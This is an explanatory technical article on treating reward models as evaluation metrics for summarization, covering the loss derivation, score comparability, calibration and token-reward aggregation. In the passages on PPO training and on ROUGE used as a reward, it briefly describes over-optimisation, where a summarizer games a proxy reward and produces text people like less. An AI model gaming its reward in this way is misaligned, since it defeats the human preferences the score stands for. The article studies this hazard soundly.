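# Using a Reward Model as an Evaluation Metric for Summaries

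## Summarization, reward models and evaluation metrics

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program, called a summarizer, to compress a long text into a short one that keeps its most important information. Developers need to know whether a new version of a summarizer is better than the old one, but paying readers to compare thousands of summaries each time is slow and expensive. So they mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate without asking readers. A reward model is a language model trained on human judgements to rate texts, and developers normally use its ratings to train a second model. Because the ratings are meant to follow human preferences, developers can easily report them as an evaluation score too.

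### Why a document has no single correct summary

An extractive summarizer copies important sentences or phrases from the document. An abstractive summarizer puts the important content in new words, as people usually do. It has to choose what to include and how to phrase it, and competent writers differ on both.

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how far people agree on content alone. They had five workers summarize each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had based their summaries on. The articles averaged between 16 and 17 sentences. On average, at least one worker highlighted 5.4 sentences per article, but three or more workers agreed on only 0.63, so many articles had no sentence that a majority had picked. When the workers instead had to write summaries that answered three set questions, the average number of sentences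 picked by a majority rose to 1.39. Part of the disagreement therefore arose because the workers had not been told what the summary was for, but a fair amount remained even with the set questions.

Phrasing and emphasis vary just as much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study, gives the example of a young man who asks Reddit for advice before a first date at the beach. His own summary describes him as "terrified" and asks what to bring. One of the study's models wrote that he was "a bit nervous and excited" and mentioned that the couple would cycle there. Both summaries are usable, but they have few words in common.

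### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE, a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin released in 2004, has long been the default way to score summaries. It compares a summary with a reference summary, a human-written one that comes with the dataset, based on exact word matches. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

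Suppose the reference reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library." The sentence "Councillors voted down a proposal to shut the library" is a good paraphrase, but it shares only three of the reference's nine words and one of its eight pairs of adjacent words. "The council approved the plan to close the library" reverses the outcome but shares eight words and six pairs.

Such cases would matter little if they averaged out over many summaries. Kryściński and colleagues checked this with 13 summarizers and 100 news articles, and had five people rate each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. Across all the summarizers, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings never rose above 0.08, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation between rankings of the summarizers was somewhat higher, at about 0.3. Using ten references instead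 of one did not help. Ratings by ordinary readers are noisy, which lowers any correlation, so no metric could have come close to 1 in this test. But the team also read 200 abstractive summaries by hand and found problems of factual consistency, which ROUGE cannot detect, in 60 of them.

### How developers build a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to evaluate summaries by directly predicting what people prefer, instead of by measuring word overlap. They first trained supervised summarizers by fine-tuning GPT-3-style language models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. To make a reward model, they took one of these summarizers and added a linear head, a small layer with randomly initialized weights that converts the model's internal state into a single number.

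The training data were comparisons. A labeller, someone the team paid to judge summaries, read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better one. The summaries came from the supervised summarizer, from later and better versions of it, from the human-written references and from various baselines. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. For each one, training tries to lower the following loss:

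loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the post, "preferred" is the summary that the labeller chose, and "rejected" is the other one. The reward model's scores for the two summaries are r(x, preferred) and r(x, rejected). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between these scores into a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive, so smaller is better. If the two summaries get the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over thousands of pairs, which widens the gap in favour of the summaries that labellers chose.

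The idea predates language models, and Lambert (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss is based on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a hidden strength p, and set the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Lambert shows that if one writes each strength as e to the power of a score, this probability becomes the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. Labellers provide only choices, and training finds scores that make those choices likely.

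Once trained, the reward model takes only the post and a summary as input. This makes it a reference-free metric, since its score doesn't depend on the wording of a particular human-written summary, as a ROUGE score does. In Stiennon and colleagues' design, the model gives one score to the whole summary and none to the intermediate steps in generating it. According to Lambert, the most common implementation today computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

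### Optimising against a reward model

The simplest way to get better summaries out of a reward model is best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues drew N summaries of the same post from the supervised summarizer, with enough randomness that the drafts differed, then scored each one and kept the highest. Lambert points out that this leaves the summarizer unchanged. The selected summaries are still distributed differently from its usual output, and KL divergence measures that difference in units called nats. For best-of-N, the divergence is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.2 nats for the best of 8, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.2 for the best of 512. Each summary shown to a reader requires N drafts, and each further nat requires more additional drafts than the last. Even so, Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on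 each answer.

In reinforcement learning, the summarizer writes a summary token by token, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the summarizer's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. To keep the summarizer from producing odd text that happens to score well, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward: R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). Here y is the summary, π(y|x) is its probability under the current summarizer, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the supervised summarizer from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over many summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two summarizers. The penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. In three runs against one reward model, β values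 of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, the last far higher than best-of-512 can reach. A summarizer that moves too far from its starting point can earn ever higher scores for summaries that people like less, which is called over-optimisation. OpenAI's public account of the work called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences".

### Two recurring datasets

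Reddit users label the short summaries they attach to their own posts "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The TL;DR dataset holds about three million of these posts. Stiennon and colleagues cut it to 123,169 posts, partly by keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on people's judgement of a summary. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, which are a small part of what people might want summarized.

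CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published alongside them. OpenAI reports that the articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. Researchers first assembled the collection to test question answering and later adopted it as a standard benchmark for summarization. It is an imperfect benchmark because journalists put the main points first. In a test by Kryściński and colleagues, readers found nearly 60% of the important information in the first third of an article. A summary that just copies the first three sentences, known as lead-3, is therefore hard to beat.

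Human-written references do not always beat lead-3 either. On a scale from 1 to 7, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the CNN/DM references 5.54. Lead-3 summaries were 50% longer, but after adjusting for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. The researchers then examined 20 cases in which the reference had lost by a wide margin. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, because the highlights often assume the reader has already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. ROUGE scores summaries by their resemblance to these references, so it also gives credit for matching their faults. Because copying the first three sentences worked so well on news articles, the team trained only on TL;DR and used CNN/DM to test whether the results would carry over to another kind of writing.

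### Training a model and reporting on one

A reward, used to train a model, and a metric, used to evaluate one, both score a text with a number that is supposed to follow human judgement. For some years, the same function served as both. Developers had trained summarizers to predict the next word of a reference summary but judged them by ROUGE, so from about 2016 several groups used ROUGE, or its counterpart in translation, BLEU, as the reward. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that models trained this way drifted towards clumsy text packed with the right words. Researchers blended in the ordinary training objective, added hand-written rewards, and then moved to metrics that compare meaning instead of wording, which reduced the problem considerably. One such metric, BLEURT, appeared in 2020 and was tested against human ratings in a public contest. By 2021,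 other researchers were trying it as a reward.

Rewards learned from human choices came from separate work on games and robots in 2017. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward for summarization from ratings of 2,500 CNN/DM summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published a much larger study the following year.

After that, the two lines of research had little to do with each other. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on metrics and as many on reward models, from 2021 to 2025, and traced their citations, about 10,000 per field per year. A citation counted as crossing between fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a keyword such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields, whereas almost 40% of citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. Gehrmann acknowledges that the figures are imprecise. The count misses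 evaluation papers that don't use the word "metric" in their title or abstract, and another search term, "policy", can match papers unrelated to reward models.

Still, the separation has limited the evidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model predicted labellers' choices better than ROUGE, summary length, the amount of copying or the probability of the summary under a supervised model. They did not test any of the meaning-based metrics that already existed, an omission that Gehrmann singles out, so the reward model outperformed only fairly weak alternatives.

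Gehrmann wants the two fields to share their methods but opposes using a reward model as a metric or a metric as a reward model. The main reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A metric also needs a definition of quality that people in other organisations can understand and apply, whereas a reward model reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the labellers' instructions. This difference is greatest for the reward models behind general chatbots, which must also cover matters such as when to refuse a request. A reward model for summaries has a narrower scope, but its scores still depend on one team's idea of a good summary.

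Suppose a team trains a new summarizer and reports that its average reward score is 1.2 points higher than the old one's. The figure takes very little compute to produce and looks like any other result in a table. What would the team have to show before a reader could take the increase as evidence that people would find the new summaries better?

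## What a reward score means and which comparisons it allows

A lead of 1.2 points in average reward score is hard to judge without knowing what a one-point difference and a score of zero mean. In theory, the training loss defines the size of a point, but it barely constrains where zero falls.

### Scores are relative to one document

The loss contains the reward model's scores only as a difference, r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected), and both summaries in a pair are of the same document x. Suppose someone takes a trained reward model and adds to every score an amount f(x) that depends only on the document:

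r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

For any two summaries y₁ and y₂ of that document, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss therefore stays the same whatever f is. Even if f were +3 for posts about dogs and −10 for posts about money, no number of ordinary comparisons would reveal it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds that f doesn't change best-of-N choices or accuracy on pairs, so the usual tests of a reward model cannot detect it either. The same cancellation occurs when developers train a language model directly on preference pairs, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training does nothing to keep the model's document-level term accurate.

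Comparing two summaries of the same document is therefore valid, because f(x) cancels. Comparing two summarizers is also valid if they summarize the same documents. If both summarize the same 1,000 posts, both averages include the same average of f(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The 1.2-point lead is valid as long as the two averages cover exactly the same documents. If the new summarizer fails to summarize 50 posts, the team has to drop those posts from the old summarizer's average too.

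The training data do not support comparing scores for summaries of different documents. If a summary of one post scores 2 and a summary of another scores 1, the gap may come entirely from f. For the same reason, the data do not support comparing a summarizer scored on one test set with a summarizer scored on another. Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare, because the size of a point can also differ. If careful labellers pick the better of two summaries 90% of the time, a model that fits their choices will score the summaries 2.2 points apart. If hastier labellers pick it 70% of the time, a model that fits their choices will score the same summaries 0.85 points apart.

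Setting a zero point for a reward model doesn't make its scores comparable across documents. At the end of training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. This subtracts the same number from every score, so f(x) can vary across documents as much as before. A summary that scores +1 scores above the average reference in the dataset, but it may still be worse than the reference for its own post. Finding out requires scoring that reference too and subtracting its score from the summary's. This removes f(x), but it makes the result depend on how good each reference is.

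### What raw scores reveal across documents anyway

The loss doesn't determine f, but f need not be random. A reward model scores every document with the same weights, so a garbled summary may well get a low score whatever it summarizes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with 500 CNN/DM articles and eight summaries of each. They pooled all 4,000 summaries, kept the 1,200 with the highest reward scores, and measured how many of a list of basic facts the kept summaries contained. To remove any document-level constant, they then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated summaries of the same article.

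Removing the constants lowered the share of facts for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one of the five drops was within the margin of error. For the sixth model, the share rose by a negligible 0.003. If the constants had been only noise, removing them should have helped. Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise comparisons, so raw scores can carry real information across documents even when the loss doesn't require it.

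That information is unreliable, though. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores. Cut-off scores did not transfer well between datasets either. A cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one part of an older collection, HelpSteer, kept 26% to 35% in the other part, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. A claim such as "80% of our summaries score above 2" therefore has little meaning outside the dataset it came from.

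A team that needs to compare summaries of different documents can train a reward model to do so. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the averages selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. It was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% of pairs correct, against 76.1%), so accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to how well a model compares across prompts. Labellers could also compare summaries of different documents directly, in which case f would no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and argues that mixed pairs can be easier to label correctly because they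 tend to differ more in quality. It is less clear whether people can sensibly say that a summary of a football report is better than a summary of a court case.

### Reading a difference as odds

Within one document, a difference in scores is a prediction about labellers. The loss treats σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) as the probability p that a labeller prefers y₁. Solving for the difference gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) )

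The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of y₁ winning, so the difference is the log-odds, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A difference of 0.5 nats means odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring summary. A difference of 1.2 means 3.3 to 1, or 77%, and a difference of 4 means 55 to 1, or 98%.

Stiennon and colleagues use this reading to defend their filtering of the TL;DR dataset. The reference summaries they removed, for their length among other reasons, scored on average more than 0.5 nats lower than those they kept, which they translate as about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. The arithmetic is right, but the removed and kept summaries belong to different posts, so the per-document constant doesn't cancel and part of the gap could reflect the posts rather than the summaries. Scoring a short and a longer summary of the same post would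 have been a cleaner check.

### Mean reward and preference rate

An average lead of 1.2 points corresponds to a 77% preference rate only if the lead is about the same on every document. When it varies, the average score and the preference rate can even favour different summarizers. Suppose summarizers A and B both summarize three documents:

| Document | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that a labeller prefers A |
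|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | −4.0 | 2% |
| Mean | −0.33 | 55% |

B's mean reward is 0.33 points higher than A's, but the model predicts that labellers would choose A's summary about 55% of the time. That figure comes from putting each document's reward gap through the sigmoid and then averaging the results. Putting the mean gap of −0.33 through the sigmoid would give 42%, which is wrong because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so A's large loss on document 3 should count for less than it does in the mean gap.

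The predicted preference rate is the figure to report when the question is which summarizer's output people would choose more often. People can also check this rate directly. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, judge their summarizers by how often labellers prefer the output to the reference. The rate also limits the influence of any one document. If A's deficit on document 3 grew from 4 points to 8, the mean lead for B would rise from 0.33 to 1.67, but the preference rate for A would stay at about 55%.

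Mean reward is more useful than preference rates for finding rare but severe failures, and for following a training run, since training optimizes it directly (apart from the KL penalty). It also gives each summarizer a single number, so the ranking is always consistent, whereas with preference rates A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A. But large gaps strongly affect the mean, and they are the hardest to estimate. The reward model predicts that the weaker summary wins about once in 56 comparisons at a gap of 4, and about once in 3,000 at a gap of 8. Few datasets contain enough comparisons of such uneven pairs to distinguish these rates. When mean reward and preference rates rank summarizers differently, a team should report both and read the summaries with the largest gaps.

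### Calibration

The percentages above are accurate only if the reward model is well calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the pairs for which it predicts a 70% preference, people prefer the predicted summary 70% of the time. A model can rank every pair correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by predicting 99% where the true figure is 70%. The sigmoid is also an assumption, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general probabilistic model.

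Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses. They converted each set of four scores into probabilities of being the best, grouped the predictions by probability, and compared each group's average probability with the share of its responses that were actually the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two areas, whereas one small error can ruin an answer in the other two. Summaries probably fall in between, because coverage varies by degrees but a single reversed fact can make a summary useless.

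A simple rescaling can correct a reward model whose points are too large or too small. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on users' reactions in real conversations, and converts their score gaps into probabilities with σ(a × gap + b). The team fitted a and b on half of a set of labelled pairs and tested the result on the other half. For summaries shown in random order, b should be close to 0, and a is the number of nats per point. If a were 0.5, a gap of 1.2 would mean a 65% preference rate instead of 77%. A few hundred new comparisons would give a rough estimate of a. Without an estimate, a reader has to assume that the log-odds reading is correct.

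### When labellers want different things

Even a well-calibrated predicted preference of 60% is ambiguous. It could mean that every labeller finds the choice close, or that 60% of them like detailed summaries and the rest firmly prefer short ones. A reward model gives each summary one score, so it has to combine these preferences, and the training loss determines how it combines them.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the alternatives. Suppose five labellers compare a long, a medium and a short summary of one article. Three of them rank the summaries long, medium, short. The other two want something brief but find the short one too thin, so they rank them medium, short, long.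 The long summary wins 60% of its comparisons, with three of the five votes against each rival. The medium one wins 70%, with two votes against the long one and all five against the short one, so it gets the highest reward. Scores fitted to these votes predict that 58% of labellers prefer the medium summary to the long one, but only 40% do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That is reasonable for many uses of summaries. A news site, for example, has to give all its readers the same text. But the result also depends on which summaries the labellers happened to compare, which is awkward for a metric. In the example, the long summary would have had the highest score if the short one had not been included.

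One also cannot read the scores as average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, one cannot tell from their choices which option has the highest average reward unless the data also record something about who made each choice. An even split of votes looks the same whether the voters hold strong opposing views or hardly care.

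Reward models also appear to do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between one large reward model's scores and human scores was 0.246 over 500 examples, and fell to 0.108 as the researchers narrowed the set towards the examples with the most disagreement. Some of this drop is expected for any metric, because disputed texts have similar average human scores, which makes them harder to rank. Still, a test set of easy comparisons would overstate how well a reward model agrees with people.

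One response is to predict how readers split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes language-model judges to estimate the probability that people would prefer one text to another. If only one vote per pair is available, training rewards the model for giving a probability close to that vote, and one version penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Thies and colleagues point to a different approach by Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train several reward functions to jointly reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators. Either method could estimate that 60% of readers would prefer a summary, but not explain what the other 40% wanted.

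### Ratings, comparisons and examples

So far, a point of reward has meant a unit of log-odds because the reward model learned from comparisons. The same score means something else if the model learned from another kind of data.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained two versions of a reward model on summary ratings between −1 and 1, each averaged over five readers. The first version minimized the squared difference between score and rating. Its scores estimate ratings, so a score of 0 means a middling summary, and adding a term f(x) that depends only on the article would increase the loss. Scores for different articles are therefore comparable to the extent that the readers used the scale in the same way. The second version converted the ratings into pairs and minimized a comparison loss. Its scores generally agreed better with the readers'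 ratings, but they have no fixed zero, and a pair rated 1.0 and 0.8 counted as much in training as a pair rated 1.0 and −1. They also caution that a good reward is not necessarily a good evaluation metric, because a reward has to identify the best summaries for one task, whereas a metric has to rank summaries at every level of quality, including those from other genres and other kinds of summarizer.

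Inverse reinforcement learning needs no judgements at all. It starts from examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would score highly. For summaries, the examples are the references. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, defined the reward as a weighted sum of four parts:

- ROUGE-L;
- novelty, the share of word sequences that don't occur in the article;
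- coverage, the overlap in words between summary and article;
- compression, the length of the summary relative to the article.

The weights started equal. Fu and colleagues then alternated between training the summarizer on the current reward and adjusting the weights, raising the weight of any part on which the references scored higher than the summarizer's output. A reference compared with itself has a perfect ROUGE-L score, so this procedure always raises the weight of ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L and novelty kept positive weights throughout, while coverage gradually lost importance.

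The resulting summarizer became more like the references. On CNN/DM its novelty score was 58.78, compared with 78.02 for the references and 14.07 for a summarizer trained in the ordinary way to predict their words. Its summaries also did worse on FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency, scoring 57.21 against 82.70 for the ordinary summarizer. The references scored only 41.43. Fu and colleagues suggest that the scores fall because heavily reworded summaries are harder to match to the article, and they still treat closeness to the references as the goal. In their human evaluation, three judges chose which of two summaries was more similar to the reference, and read the article only when they needed it to decide. They picked the new method's summary 55.67% of the time, which is evidence that its summaries are more like the references but doesn't show whether readers would find them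 better.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) learned a reward for each token from example summaries instead of choosing the reward's components in advance. In the version they tested, they also used some of the model's own attempts. On TL;DR, the total reward for a summary had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, 0.41 with ROUGE-2 and 0.65 with a variant of ROUGE-L. For a model trained only to predict the next word, the correlations were all about −0.05. This result is impressive because the learned reward doesn't use the reference summary that ROUGE requires. But the researchers didn't compare the rewards with human preferences. They also computed the correlations over the whole validation set, so the figures don't show how well the reward would separate two summaries of the same post.

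A reward learned from examples therefore measures, at best, how much a summary resembles the references. On CNN/DM, resemblance is a poor measure of what people want, because labellers rated lead-3, the article's opening, above the references even after adjusting for length (5.68 against 5.54). A perfect measure of resemblance would still rank the references above lead-3.

The length-adjusted margin is small and depends on a minority of articles. Labellers rated the opening at least 3 points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and the reference at least 3 points higher than the opening in only 7. Leaving out those 20 cases would improve the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is more than the adjusted gap. But the researchers mostly found the reference at fault in those cases, so likeness to the reference is a bad target there. Length cannot explain another of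 Stiennon and colleagues' results, in which T5, fine-tuned on the CNN/DM references, wrote summaries of almost exactly the same length as the references and scored 5.92. On TL;DR, labellers preferred the output of the smaller summarizer trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time. A reward based on likeness would tend to score the preferred summaries below the references.

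## Turning token rewards into one score for a summary

A language model reads text one token at a time, and most scorers built from one can produce a number at every token. A 40-token summary therefore comes with 40 numbers, which have to be reduced to a single reward score. For some models only the last number is meaningful, while for others every number is a token reward and the score depends on an aggregation rule, such as the sum or the average, whose choice can reverse the ranking of two summaries.

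### Reward models that score the whole summary

The linear head of an ordinary reward model can compute a score at every token in the text, but the training loss uses only the score at the last token. This token is a special end marker that the training code adds after each summary.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR experiments with open models and printed the reward head's output at each token of one summary. The values for the first six tokens, which begin "Been with GF for", are between −7.04 and −4.47. The values for the closing words "leave me alone" are −4.63, −3.93 and −1.83. The question mark gets 0.24, and the end marker gets 0.65, which is the summary's reward score. Across all the outputs they examined, from all their summarizers and reward models, the values before the end marker were almost always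 negative.

A likely reason is that a summary cut off mid-sentence resembles a bad one. But training never checked these earlier values against a human choice, so averaging them into the score is unjustified. The eleven values that Huang and colleagues print average −3.94, a figure with no known relation to what labellers prefer. Summing the values would be worse. Nearly all of them are negative, so the total would fall with almost every extra word and rank summaries largely by how short they are.

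PPO also trains a value network, whose output is easy to confuse with token rewards. At each token, this network predicts the total reward the summarizer will have earned by the end of the text. Huang and colleagues start it from the reward model's weights and describe the trained network as effectively a reward model for each token. Training does shape its output at every position, but each value predicts the same final total. Adding up the values would count the expected reward once per token, so a long summary would get a large score just for being long.

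### Preparing the text for scoring

Small differences in input formatting can change the score, even when the evaluator knows which token to read. Human-written references and summaries from other systems are usually plain text, so the evaluator has to add the end marker. The rest of the input should also follow the training format. For TL;DR, that means the forum name, the title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and then the summary, with a space before its first word.

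Padding can make the code read the wrong token. To process several summaries at once, software extends the shorter ones to a common length with padding tokens. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the value at the position before it, which holds the end marker. Many projects use the end marker itself as padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this because a summarizer trained that way may never learn to stop. The scoring code would also treat the real end marker as padding and read the token before it, so the score in the example above would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. Padding on the left instead of the right makes little difference if the code handles it correctly. For the largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the average difference was about 0.0005.

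A summary has no defined score if it lacks an end marker, which happens when the summarizer reaches its length limit before finishing or the scoring code cuts off a long input. In training, Huang and colleagues cut each generated text at its first end marker and gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text that had none. They suspect that OpenAI's original code did the same. The −1 trains a summarizer to finish in time but doesn't measure quality. For one post in their paper, the largest reward model scored the human-written reference at −1.66 and a supervised summarizer's output at −3.42, so an unfinished text with the fixed −1 would have ranked above both. For an evaluation, it is better to raise the limit until nearly all summaries end on their own, and to report how many still do not. If the limit is part of the product, the evaluator can add an end marker to the cut-off text and score what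 readers would see.

Long documents also have to be shortened. The TL;DR code allows 512 tokens for the post and its labels, and removes whole paragraphs from the end of longer texts. In one example this cut the input from 519 tokens to 449. The reward model can't check a summary against paragraphs that were removed, so an accurate detail from the end of a post may look invented. This problem is worse for news articles because they are longer. Huang and colleagues needed room for 2,021 tokens to hold a CNN/DM article with its summary, compared with 638 for TL;DR. Summaries from two summarizers must at least be scored against the same shortened document, or the per-document constant won't cancel when their scores are compared.

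Finally, a logged "reward" may include the KL penalty. PPO code typically subtracts a small penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end. In one log that Huang and colleagues show, the reward model's score is 4.50 and all the other numbers are penalties, so only the 4.50 belongs in an evaluation. The penalty depends on how probable the text is under the summarizer and under its starting model, so two summarizers that wrote the same summary could receive different totals, and a human-written summary would have no natural penalty.

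### Four aggregation rules

Some models do give every token a reward that is meant to count. If a summary has T tokens with rewards r₁ to r_T, the common ways of turning them into one score are:

- the sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T;
- the average, which is the sum divided by T;
- the minimum, the lowest of the T rewards;
- the last value, r_T.

Suppose a document has two summaries. Summary P has five tokens with rewards 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Summary Q has twelve tokens, each with a reward of 0.3 except the fourth, which has −0.3, perhaps because it is a wrong name.

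| Rule | P | Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.0 | Q |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.25 | P |
| Minimum | 0 | −0.3 | P |
| Last value | 0 | 0.3 | Q |

Each rule corresponds to a different idea of a good summary. Under the sum, Q's additional content outweighs its mistake. The average measures quality per token, so leaving out anything that scores below the summary's average raises the score, even if the omitted content is useful. The minimum scores a summary by its worst token, which might suit an evaluation where a single false statement is unacceptable. The last value suits a whole-summary model, because that model's final output covers the entire text. With token rewards, the last value is only the reward for the final token, which is often a full stop or the end marker.

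Averaging also requires deciding which tokens to count. In *TIAO*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) train summarizers on CNN/DM and average a measure of how strongly each word depends on the article. They exclude everything after the first end marker from both the total and the count. Otherwise, padding would dilute the averages of short summaries.

### Models trained to give token rewards

People compare whole summaries and rarely mark individual words, so a model has to learn token rewards from judgements of complete texts. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) include the rule for combining token rewards in the training loss. Their model gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, the rule turns these into a score for the whole text, and training adjusts the rewards until the scores reproduce a given ranking of several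 texts. When there are two texts and the rule is a sum, the loss is the pairwise loss that Stiennon and colleagues used.

Summing the rewards can favor longer texts, because no reward is negative and an extra token therefore never lowers the total. Yang and colleagues compare a text of 5 tokens with one of 15, where every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so the longer text scores higher although its tokens are no better. Their alternative multiplies the average reward by the mean length of the texts being compared, here 10. The short text then scores (10/5) × 5 = 10 and the long one (10/15) × 15 = 10.

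The multiplication keeps the averages on roughly the same scale as sums. It doesn't affect which summary wins, but it changes the size of the gap, which the loss treats as log-odds. P and Q have a mean length of 8.5 tokens, so their scaled averages are 3.4 and 2.1. If the scores came from such a model, the predicted share of labellers who prefer P would be 78%. With the unscaled averages, 0.40 and 0.25, it would be 54%, while with the sums, 73% would be predicted to prefer Q. The scaling also makes P's score depend on the length of the summary it is compared with, which is awkward for a metric. A team that wants one fixed score per summary would have to multiply by a fixed length and then check the predicted percentages again.

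Yang and colleagues also tried smooth versions of the minimum and the maximum. Their soft minimum is −β log( exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_T/β) ), again multiplied by the mean length, where β is a constant that controls the smoothing. Length affects this score because the formula adds a term for each token, although they describe the rule as unaffected by length. With β = 2, the value they used, 5 tokens with a reward of 0 give −3.2 before scaling, and 15 tokens with a reward of 1 give −4.4. The short text scores higher even though each of its tokens has the lowest possible reward. The soft maximum instead favours long texts.

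To compare the rules, Yang and colleagues trained small summarizers to imitate reference summaries, giving more weight to tokens with high rewards. On CNN/DM, the summarizer trained with the average scored 40.94 on ROUGE-1, compared with 40.78 for the soft minimum, 40.70 for the sum and 39.98 for the soft maximum. The order was the same on XSum, another collection of news summaries. The researchers conclude that a few key words are not enough to identify a good summary, which would explain the soft maximum's low scores. The length effect in their formula could also contribute.

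The gap between the average and the sum is small but larger than the variation between training runs. Still, it is weak evidence about which rule makes the better metric. The rankings used in training came from METEOR, an older metric that compares a summary with its reference, rather than from people, and the test also compared summaries with references. The experiment also tested the summarizers that resulted from each rule, not how well each rule ranks finished summaries. Yang and colleagues asked 20 people to rate summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The method with the average scored 3.61, ahead of the best rival at 3.29 and behind the references at 3.88, but the raters saw no summaries from the versions with other rules.

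### The reward implicit in a DPO model

A language model trained on preferences can also score summaries without a separate reward model. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a summarizer directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries. Its reward formula follows from the reinforcement-learning problem that PPO is used to solve.

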